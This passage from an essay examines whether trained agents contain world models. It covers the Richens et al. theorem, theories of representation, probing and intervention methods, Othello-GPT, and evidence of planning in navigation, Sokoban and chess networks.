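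Real agents often choose at random between actions and rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, δ must be less than 0.5. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin for every bet and still win at least half as often as the best policy, while its choices would reveal nothing about P. The error bound is also larger for these agents. For P = 0.5, 50 visits and δ = 0, it is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent.

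His result for partly hidden environments is odder. Suppose every state looks the same to the agent, so it never knows where it is. One can still work out the transition probabilities from its bets, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the patch of carpet and turn left there 100 times. It therefore needs no skill at finding its way and only has to get its first action right, which is where it places its bet.

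Cifuentes points out that the result depends heavily on how the goals are stated. They concern the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without ever being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Both qualifications matter a great deal for a robot with a camera, because engineers usually reward robots for finishing quickly, and some base the reward on what the sensors register.

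He also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough. These resemble the bets in the experiments, whereas "at most 30 successes out of 100" covers more than 10²⁵ different sequences of successes and failures, and we might doubt that any real agent could take such a goal as input. Suppose a perfect agent prefers a bet on three failures in a row to a bet on one success, but prefers a bet on one success to a bet on four failures in a row. The first preference implies that (1 − P)³ ≥ P and the second that P ≥ (1 − P)⁴, so P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

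### The lookup table

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the whole policy of an agent with these abilities could calculate the transition probabilities. They write that such an agent "must have learned" a world model and that the model is encoded in its policy, but the theorem does not establish how the agent gets from a history and a goal to an action.

A robot could choose its actions from an enormous table instead of a network. Each line of the table lists a history, a goal and an action, and the robot takes the action listed for its current history and goal. If the entries are good enough, the robot satisfies every assumption of the theorem, and the engineers can recover P = 0.30 from its bets.

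Yet no line of the table contains the 30% success rate for a left turn on the carpet. The engineers get that figure by comparing the line for k = 29 with the line for k = 30, which the robot never does. When its goal is to reach the door, the robot reads the lines about the door, and scrambling all the lines about bets would not change its route. The engineers can therefore recover the probability from the table, but no part of the robot uses it to choose an action.

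The proof doesn't support the word "learned" either, because the theorem applies to any policy that meets the standard, however the policy was produced. A table filled in by random keystrokes would meet the standard if every entry happened to be right, though nobody would say the table had learned anything.

A real network could not store such a table. Even in the small environment of the experiments, there could be nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ different histories after ten actions, and the table would need a line for each of them under every goal. A real network has far fewer weights than that, so it has to compute its answers, and the most efficient way to compute good answers to many questions about one environment may well be to keep a model of the environment and use it. This is a good reason to expect world models in capable networks, but it relies on premises about the size of networks and what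 training tends to produce, and neither is part of the theorem. A network might also use a patchwork of shortcuts that is much smaller than the table and still contains no general predictor.

Richens and colleagues also claim that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of those activations. But the activations on one occasion determine one action, given one history and one goal. Estimating P requires observing the agent's choices under many goals, each of which produces different activations. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that any single pattern of activations carries information about P. If the network contains the model at all, the model could just as well be spread across the weights.

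Elsewhere they say, more modestly, that the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else, and that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

The theorem also leaves little room for error, though many philosophers think a representation must be able to be wrong. It assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the recovered model has to be roughly right. Richens and colleagues offer another version in which the model can be badly wrong. If an agent acts competently by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. A robot that overestimated its grip on the carpet might switch bets at k = 60, and the engineers would learn that its model put P at about 0.60. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem does not.

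### What each theory of representation can take from the result

The lookup table is least problematic for an instrumentalist. On this view, a system has beliefs whenever we can predict its behaviour well by taking Dennett's intentional stance, whether a network or a table produces that behaviour.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) develop this approach mathematically. They describe an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the two machines, once in it, never leave. The observer can then interpret each agent state x as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in that set.

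Suppose a thermostat's heater warms a room by one degree a minute when it is on, and the room cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 22 degrees and on again at 20. Once this cycle is under way, the room is always at 20 or 21 degrees when the thermostat's state is "on", and at 21 or 22 when it is "off". So we can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned in this way always change as they should when the agent acts and receives new input, if we allow the agent to forget things. For instance, if the thermostat senses 21 degrees in its "on" state, it stays "on", and the belief is still "20 or 21", which is true but less precise than it could have been.

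The theorem covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so we have to interpret it as always having the same belief, and Virgo and colleagues agree that this interpretation is not worth taking seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she rules out suspects, and place most interesting systems between the two. They also hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. Someone who chose a different set of good combinations might attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

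The result of Richens and colleagues gives an instrumentalist a firmer basis for attributing a particular model to an agent. Many interpretations fit a thermostat, but if an agent does well on enough goals, its choices fix every transition probability to within the error bound. Two observers who assume that it is pursuing those goals competently therefore can't disagree by much about its model. However, the instrumentalist gives up the idea that the model explains the behaviour. In the lookup table, the model summarises what the robot would do but does not cause it. For a representationalist, who requires beliefs to play a causal role, the table gives no reason to attribute beliefs to the robot.

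A teleosemanticist would ask which internal state has the function of corresponding to the transition probabilities, and how it got that function. The theorem supplies part of an answer. If an agent does well at many long tasks only when its choices fit the probabilities, then that fit helps explain why training kept the policies that had it. This resembles Millikan's explanation of how past dives saved beavers. But it explains the success of the whole policy. To identify a representation, we would have to find a state inside the agent that varies with the environment, and a consumer that relied on that state during training. The randomly typed table has no history of selection, so on Millikan's theory it represents nothing, however well it works.

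The goals in the proof raise another problem for this theory. Nobody rewards a robot for betting on 100 left turns. If a robot trained to fetch and carry also bet well, its success at betting couldn't explain why training shaped it as it did. The betting would be a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. It might be good evidence of a state that training had selected for planning routes, but the state would get its function from that planning.

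On the guidance theory, what the table robot represents depends on what it uses to guide its actions. It uses one line at a time, and each line specifies an action but not how likely a turn is to succeed. The estimate of 0.30 guides the engineers, who might use it to decide whether to replace the carpet. If the robot had a state that rose and fell with the slipperiness of the floor and made it take longer but safer routes, a guidance theorist could say, without relying on the theorem, that the state represents how slippery the floor is.

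The theorem comes close to satisfying those who require a structural match, but it falls short. The pattern of an agent's bets matches the pattern of transition probabilities. If a left turn is more likely to succeed on floorboards than on carpet, the robot switches bets at a higher k on floorboards. But these are relations among the things the robot would do, and Gładziejewski's two-factor theory concerns the structure of whatever guides it. Moving one bridge on a map affects every route that crosses it, whereas the table lists those routes on separate lines, so changing one leaves the others as they were. If a network contains something like a map, altering one part of that map should change the agent's behaviour on many tasks at once, in consistent ways. We cannot tell from the policy alone whether a network contains such a map, because the table and the map-reader can have exactly the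 same policy.

### Why one task is not enough

The original dock robot is outside the scope of the theorem for a simpler reason. It has a single task and doesn't take goals as input, so the engineers can't offer it a bet. They can only observe what it does on its way to the dock.

The robot could behave the same way in very different environments. When the green light is on the left, the robot turns left, and if the turn fails, it sees the light in the same place and tries again. This policy is equally sensible whether a turn succeeds 95% of the time or 30% of the time. The robot needs about 1.05 attempts per turn on average in the first case and about 3.3 in the second, but its rule for choosing an action is the same in both. So we can't infer from the policy which environment the robot is in. Even if the robot needed hundreds of steps to get to its dock, it would still need no information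 about how likely each turn was to succeed.

If the robot had a second task, choosing between a short route over the loose carpet and a long one over floorboards, the better choice would depend on how often turns failed on the carpet. Its choice would then put a limit on P, and each further decision of this kind could narrow the range. An agent trained on varied tasks therefore needs information that an agent trained on one task does not, much as Wentworth's repaired theorem suggests.

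This makes the theorem more relevant to agents that follow instructions, such as robots that take spoken commands or programs that operate a computer for their users. It doesn't apply to them directly, because their environments are not in practice finite and unchanging, and nobody has measured their failure rate over all goals of a given depth. Richens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem strongly supports this conclusion if it means that a highly flexible agent must in some way be sensitive to how its environment works. But "model-free" describes a way of training, and the theorem doesn't rule out training a flexible agent that way. It implies only that if the training succeeds, someone could work out the transition probabilities from the resulting policy.

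## What probing a network's activations can establish

Behaviour alone can't show whether a robot looks up its actions in a table or uses something like a map, so researchers have to examine its internal workings. With a neural network, they usually start by training a probe, a small model that predicts a feature of the world from the network's activations.

### How a probe works

Suppose the engineers want to know whether one layer of the dock robot's network registers which side the dock is on. They show the robot thousands of camera images, record the layer's activations for each one, and label each image "left" or "right". A linear probe then estimates the probability of "left" as

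p(left) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. If the layer has only two units, with h = (2, 1), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1, then the score w · h + b is 2 and p(left) is 0.88. These figures are invented, as are all the robot's figures below.

Training the probe adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, without changing the network's own weights. The engineers then test the probe on images not used in training. If it does well, they know they can decode the side of the dock from this layer with just a weighted sum of activations.

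When a linear probe does well on a layer, it shows more than that the layer carries the information. Baker and colleagues distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a usable format. The output of the retina contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it much further before that information is easy to read off, so a linear probe would do badly on the retina. When a probe does well on a network, a later layer could pick up the feature in a single step, because later layers also take weighted sums. The probe's success doesn't show that any later layer does so.

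### Other explanations for a high score

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned to compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give an extreme example. Some captioning systems use a language model trained to write captions from the activations of an image network whose weights stay fixed. We could call the language model an enormous probe, but we wouldn't conclude that the image network already contained the captions.

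This is a reason to prefer linear probes, which can compute less on their own. But Davies and Khakzar note that networks are highly non-linear and may encode some features in ways a linear probe would miss.

Hewitt and Liang devised a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They were studying ELMo, a language model, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activations, choosing from 45 tags. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with this task. A probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as

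selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random tags, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

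Another check is to probe an untrained network, whose weights are random. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's basic word encodings, and 96.6% on ELMo's own second layer. The probe's selectivity differed more, at 20.6 on the untrained layer and 31.4 on the trained one. Hewitt and Liang take this to mean that the probe relied much more on recognising individual words when the layer was untrained. If so, the similar accuracies don't show that training taught the layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

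The engineers could run both checks on the robot. They photograph the room many times from each of 200 marked spots, moving the dock between photographs. For the control task, they toss a coin for each spot and give every photograph from that spot the same label, "left" or "right", wherever the dock is. These are their invented results:

| Probe | Side of dock, trained network | Side of dock, untrained network | Random labels, trained network | Selectivity |
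|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 88% | 61% | 36 points |
| Two-layer | 98% | 96% | 93% | 5 points |

The two-layer probe's 98% means very little, because the probe does almost as well on an untrained network and can memorise most of a set of arbitrary labels. The linear probe is more informative, but even random weights preserve a lot of information about where green light falls in the image. Training accounts for the linear probe's rise from 88% to 97%.

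Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective in the study, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The doubt seems fair, since a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations identify the word. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes than for measuring what a network encodes.

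Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels also doesn't show whether the probe has found the feature or something that usually accompanies it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, overlooks this when it says that high selectivity shows that a network "genuinely encodes the target property". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better control. Its probes take an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether inserting it into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state occurred. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than these controls, so they had detected something besides position.

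A probe may find a feature that the network never uses. Baker and colleagues suggest, for example, that a rat's brain might contain easily decodable details about the texture of a maze's walls, although the rat doesn't need them to find the food.

### From decoding to use

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change its activations and see what it does. One method is to remove the feature by subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along the probe's direction:

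h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

With the numbers above, this changes h from (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.6). The probe now outputs 0.27 for every image. If the robot reaches its dock as reliably as before, it wasn't relying on this direction, or it has a backup. If it starts to miss the dock, the engineers should also try removing directions at random, because almost any damage might make it miss.

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another. The engineers could record the robot's activations when the dock is on the right and insert them when the dock is on the left. Copying an entire layer would show only that the layer affects behaviour, which they already know. They would learn more by copying only the part that lies along w. If the robot then turns right, that part can control its turns.

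Researchers can also steer the robot by adding a multiple of the probe's direction w to the activations h, so that h′ = h + αw. With α = −1, the activations move from (2, 1) to (0, 2), and p(left) falls from 0.88 to 0.05. If the robot now turns right even though the dock is on its left, the direction affects its behavior as well as letting researchers decode the dock's position. However, a large α can produce activations that never occur in normal operation, and the network's response to them may tell us little about how it usually works.

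### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of these methods is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), for which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello rather than to play it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, with no depiction of the board or statement of the rules.

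After training, the network's highest-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another network without any of the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, misclassifying 20.4% of squares even at the best layer, compared with 26.7% for probes trained on an untrained network. With two-layer probes, the error rate fell to 1.7%, while on an untrained network it never fell below 25.4%.

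Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* how such a result could mislead. The network's activations might record only the list of moves, while the probe has learned the rules of Othello and computes the board from that list. Probes do poorly on untrained networks, which is evidence against this explanation but not decisive, since training might have made the list of moves easier to decode without producing a representation of the board.

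Li and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then ran the rest of the network. If the altered board had nine legal moves, they compared these with the network's top nine predictions, counting as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could produce, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

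The linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues were testing for the wrong feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This suits its task, because the same rule then covers both players' moves. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" misclassified only 0.4% of squares at the best layer, while a linear probe for black, white and empty misclassified 25%.

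Nanda and colleagues also flipped a disc by adding one direction to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10. Erasing a disc in the same way reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. These results largely remove the worry that the probe itself computes the board, because a linear probe is too simple to work out from a list of moves which discs have changed colour.

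A probe could still exploit an easier feature. Most of a board can be predicted from who placed each disc and where, ignoring later changes of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the accuracy of this prediction as the baseline a probe has to beat. The linear black/white probe, with an accuracy of 0.745, falls below the baseline, so it provides no evidence that the network keeps track of changes of colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" has an accuracy of 0.986, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so controlling for the easier feature strengthens the main claim.

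A network can encode the state of a game board without having learned a general rule for updating it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that Othello-GPT works out the board from many independent rules, each covering a small area. For example, when a player has placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but when it is wrong, other rules have to correct it.

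The same seems to be true of how the network chooses moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. In three of the later layers, the researchers found individual neurons that detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off pattern-detecting neurons in the later layers, except the last, reduced the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and barely affected other moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since automated the search by checking how well a decision tree at most four levels deep can predict a neuron's activity from the board.

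The network doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet when they edited its representation of the board late in the game, its predictions still changed to match, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network seems to have more than one way to arrive at a legal move.

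*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with an internal model of both the board and the rules. The evidence for the board is much better than the evidence for the rules. However, a patchwork of local rules is not clear evidence that the network lacks an algorithm. A commenter on the interim report points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves runs a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated computations if a computer ran them all at once. Another commenter adds that the network's design prevents it from using its finished board at one move to compute the board at the next, which rules out the neatest methods.

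Most of these papers report a state representation, though they call it a "world model". The probes and edits don't test whether the network could predict the board after a move that nobody has made.

### Harding's criteria

The philosopher Harding has proposed three criteria that connect these methods to theories of representation. A pattern of activations represents a feature only if the pattern carries information about that feature (Information), the system uses that information to perform its task (Use), and the pattern can misrepresent the feature (Misrepresentation). *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses all three.

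In Othello-GPT, probes test for Information if the researchers also run controls. Interventions test for Use, because changing a disc on the network's internal board would not change its moves if the network did not use that board.

Misrepresentation is harder to test. When Li and colleagues edit the network's activations to flip a disc, it predicts moves that would be legal on the edited board but may be illegal on the real one. It is natural to say that the network now has the board wrong, but the experimenters caused that error, and it would be better to find errors that the network makes by itself. A probe that reports the wrong colour isn't enough, because the mistake might be the probe's. That would be much less likely if the network also predicted an illegal move that would have been legal on the board the probe reported. The rule about A4 suggests where to look for such errors, because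 it still applies when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and the network then takes more layers to get those squares right.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* applies criteria like these to a simpler network. Part of the network's task is to judge whether two inputs are the same, for example whether two faces have the same expression. If the relevant internal state has the value for "same" when the expressions differ, and this causes the network to answer wrongly, misrepresentation helps explain the error.

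*Representation in large language models* objects that the criteria are tied to a task, so a state might represent something when the network does one task but not another. This makes it harder to explain a range of behaviour by a single representation. The paper also drops the Misrepresentation criterion, because it holds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. The remaining test is easier to apply, but a state can meet the Information and Use criteria for several features at once, and dropping the requirement of possible error leaves one fewer way to choose between them.

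### When interventions mislead

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that it uses a feature. Researchers write down a simple algorithm for the task, with named variables. For two-digit addition, one variable might record whether the ones column carries. The network passes the test if patching some part of it always has the same effect on the answer as changing the variable in the algorithm.

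The relevant part is rarely a single neuron, so researchers first look for an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the activations that gives the variable its own coordinate. The map can be a simple rotation or much more complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a suitable map always exists if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, and shows that researchers can find such maps even for networks that can't do the task. Roughly, as long as different inputs produce different activations, a flexible enough map can sort them by any feature we like and turn each patched result into activations that produce the answer we want. We would then be crediting the network with something the map computes.

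Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can mislead. They imagine a language model that makes its verbs agree with their subjects, so "the man" takes "is" and "the men" takes "are". They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before.

Suppose the gender neuron has a value of −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model chooses its verb by a second coordinate, writing "are" when that coordinate is above zero. Both words are singular, so both have a value of −0.5 (an invented figure) on the second coordinate. An experimenter then patches along the diagonal between the two coordinates, copying from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The sentences differ by 2 on the first coordinate, and the patch spreads this difference equally over both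 coordinates, adding 1 to each. The gender neuron goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect, but the verb coordinate goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model writes "are". The experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

This can happen in real networks. Sutter and colleagues trained maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and found one that seemed to locate the carry variable in the language model Llama3.1-8b. Adding 27 + 64 involves a carry and adding 18 + 11 does not, so patching from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Many of their patches had this kind of effect. But when they removed the two dimensions that the patches relied on, the model's accuracy on its sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that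 the model doesn't normally use those two dimensions to add, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which a patch combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may lie partly along directions that later layers don't use, so a patch isn't misleading just because it includes one. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't justify trusting the patch in the imaginary model, which never uses gender to choose a verb.

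The edits to Othello-GPT seem less vulnerable to this problem. Chance connections might let one direction control one output, but they are much less likely to let dozens of directions, one for each square, each change a whole set of legal moves in the right way.

### Features that always occur together

None of these methods can distinguish features that always occur together. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, discuss a network that supposedly learned to represent the age of faces but could have learned only to detect the appearance of age, such as wrinkles and longer earlobes. They argue that if someone paints wrinkles on a young face and the network classifies it as old, the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles were there.

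In the dock robot's training images, the lamp is on the left exactly when the dock is. A probe for the lamp's side and a probe for the dock's side would have the same label for every image, so training would give them the same weights. The control task would also give them the same selectivity. If the engineers steer the robot by adding the probe's direction and it turns left, they have shown that the direction controls turning, but not whether it represents the lamp's side or the dock's. A shuffled control can't separate the two either, because no two images show the lamp in the same place and the dock in different places.

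Othello-GPT's discs were easier to interpret because "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs only on every other move. On the moves between, the black discs are the opponent's. To get similar evidence about the robot, the engineers would have to separate the lamp from the dock. That would show them which of the two affects the state, but on Millikan's theory a state can represent something that has no effect on it.

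### What the theories still need

Even if a probe decodes a feature, passes every control, and gives a direction that reliably changes what the network does, a teleosemanticist would still need to know whether the state got its function from training, because these experiments examine only the finished network. For Othello-GPT, we can at least say what such a function might be. The later layers would be the consumer of the internal board, and their predictions tended to be right during training when that board matched the real one. This is the kind of explanation Millikan looks for, if adjusting weights counts as the right sort of selection, as Goldstein and Levinstein think it does.

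Defenders of the guidance theory would accept that the internal board guides the network's output, but they also need to know what that output is directed at. Othello-GPT gets no feedback about any board and does nothing to check one, so it is doubtful that its predictions count as actions. The dock robot is a better candidate, but a probe can't find what its action is directed at. To find that, the engineers would have to watch the robot correct its course.

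On a structural theory, the network represents the board only if the relations among its internal states match the relations among squares and its success depends on this match. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes and joined the points for neighbouring squares. The plot for the untrained network showed a jumbled version of the board's grid, and the plot for the trained one showed a somewhat clearer grid. They did not test whether disturbing this arrangement makes the network predict worse. Their edits show that changing one disc alters many possible moves consistently, as we would expect of a map. But separate local rules that all depended on the same disc would have the same effect, even if the network contained nothing arranged like a board.

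## What has been found inside trained agents

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves, but it doesn't choose moves to win. Researchers have used similar methods on networks that act to reach a goal. For each network, we can ask whether it has a state representation, a world model that predicts where an action would lead, and the ability to plan. We can also ask whether an intervention showed that the network's behaviour depends on what the researchers found.

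We need a definition of planning that doesn't assume a purpose-built world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. By this standard, a driver who knows where she is but just follows the road signs has a state representation but isn't planning.

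### A floor plan in the memory of a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find their way through virtual copies of real houses without vision. Each agent receives the coordinates of a target, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start, along with its own position and heading. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. It has no sensor for walls. Its memory is a general-purpose recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next. The agent is rewarded for approaching and reaching the target, and nothing in the network's design favours building a map.

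In houses that were new to it, the agent reached the target 95.1% of the time. It scored 62.9% on a measure that compares its path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero. A simple rule that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits scored 46.0% on the same measure, even with an oracle choosing which way to turn at each wall. With no memory of earlier steps, the agent almost never succeeded, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

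A linear probe predicted from the agent's memory whether the last move had ended in a collision, with 98% accuracy. A larger decoder network used the agent's final memory to draw a floor plan of the area near the agent's path. The researchers scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the real plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path. The plans were rough, and the decoder contributed some general patterns it had learned about houses, such as corridors having two parallel walls. But it could have learned those patterns in both cases, so the difference must come from the trained agent's memory.

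Wijmans and colleagues then copied the first agent's final memory into a second agent and sent it from the same start to the same target. It scored 85.0% for efficiency, 13 points more than one that began with an empty memory. The agent with the copied memory skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed space that the first agent had never entered. The memory helped just as much on the way back. This is good evidence that the memory contained information about the layout of the house, not only a list of past moves.

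However, the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories. The transplant therefore shows that another network can learn to navigate by this information, but it doesn't show that the first agent navigated by it. Shortening the first agent's memory showed that the agent used it, but this removed everything older than a certain number of steps, whether or not it had to do with the layout.

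The finding also didn't clearly carry over to agents with a depth camera. Floor plans from a trained sighted agent's memory were slightly worse than those from an untrained one by the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better by another measure (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps form only when the task has no easier solution. This fits Brooks's view that a robot has little need to store what it can sense again. It also fits another result from Wijmans and colleagues, in which blind agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned its shortest routes and then failed in every new house.

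### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network called DRC and trained it on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. It has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. It rivalled agents with purpose-built world models, and it solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. This behaviour suggests planning, though other mechanisms could also produce it.

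Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC network. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent itself would enter each square. Each probe had only 160 parameters and received only the activations for its own square, yet these probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for a few steps. Sometimes an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it.

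To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route at its start. In the last layer, these edits made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. A trial counted only if the agent also solved the level.

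The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, because it consisted mainly of examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, improved on it by examining the weights of another DRC network. The network's activations form grids called channels, with one number for each square of the board. Many channels store the plan directly, such as one that is high wherever the network is going to push a box to the right. When the researchers erased what 59 of these "path channels" had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. It dropped by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the path channels, and by 10.5% when they erased the 37 channels that don't store paths.

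The network's weights extend a path square by square. If a channel for "right" is active at one square, the weights pass that activation to the next square on the right, which is where the push would take the box. Walls contribute negative values that stop the path. These values can spread back along the path and erase it, so another route takes over. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a learned transition model, and they found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

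This seems to me the best evidence that model-free training can produce both planning and part of a world model.

Some of the match between network and board came from the network's design, which gives every square its own place in each channel and applies the same weights everywhere, but the network learned where a push takes a box. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

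### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which plays well without search. Leela's engineers trained the network to reproduce the search program's preferences among moves, so it had to predict the results of looking ahead.

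The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network chooses the sacrifice by looking ahead, something inside it should register the rook's move, which is the third in the sequence.

The network has separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They made a small change to a position, chosen to affect this network's choice of move much more than the weaker network's. They then copied a square's activations from a run on the changed position into a run on the original. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first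 move lands, the most influential of the other squares had an average effect of 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, although it is one of about 1.5 million such connections. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

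These results show that the network uses information about a later move to choose its current one. The evidence for a world model is less direct. Some of the network's connections follow how knights, bishops and rooks move, and blocking the relevant ones often made the network much less likely to find the right move. But its designers had built in information about which squares a piece could reach from any given square. Jenner and colleagues also looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since reported that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies a lot between positions.

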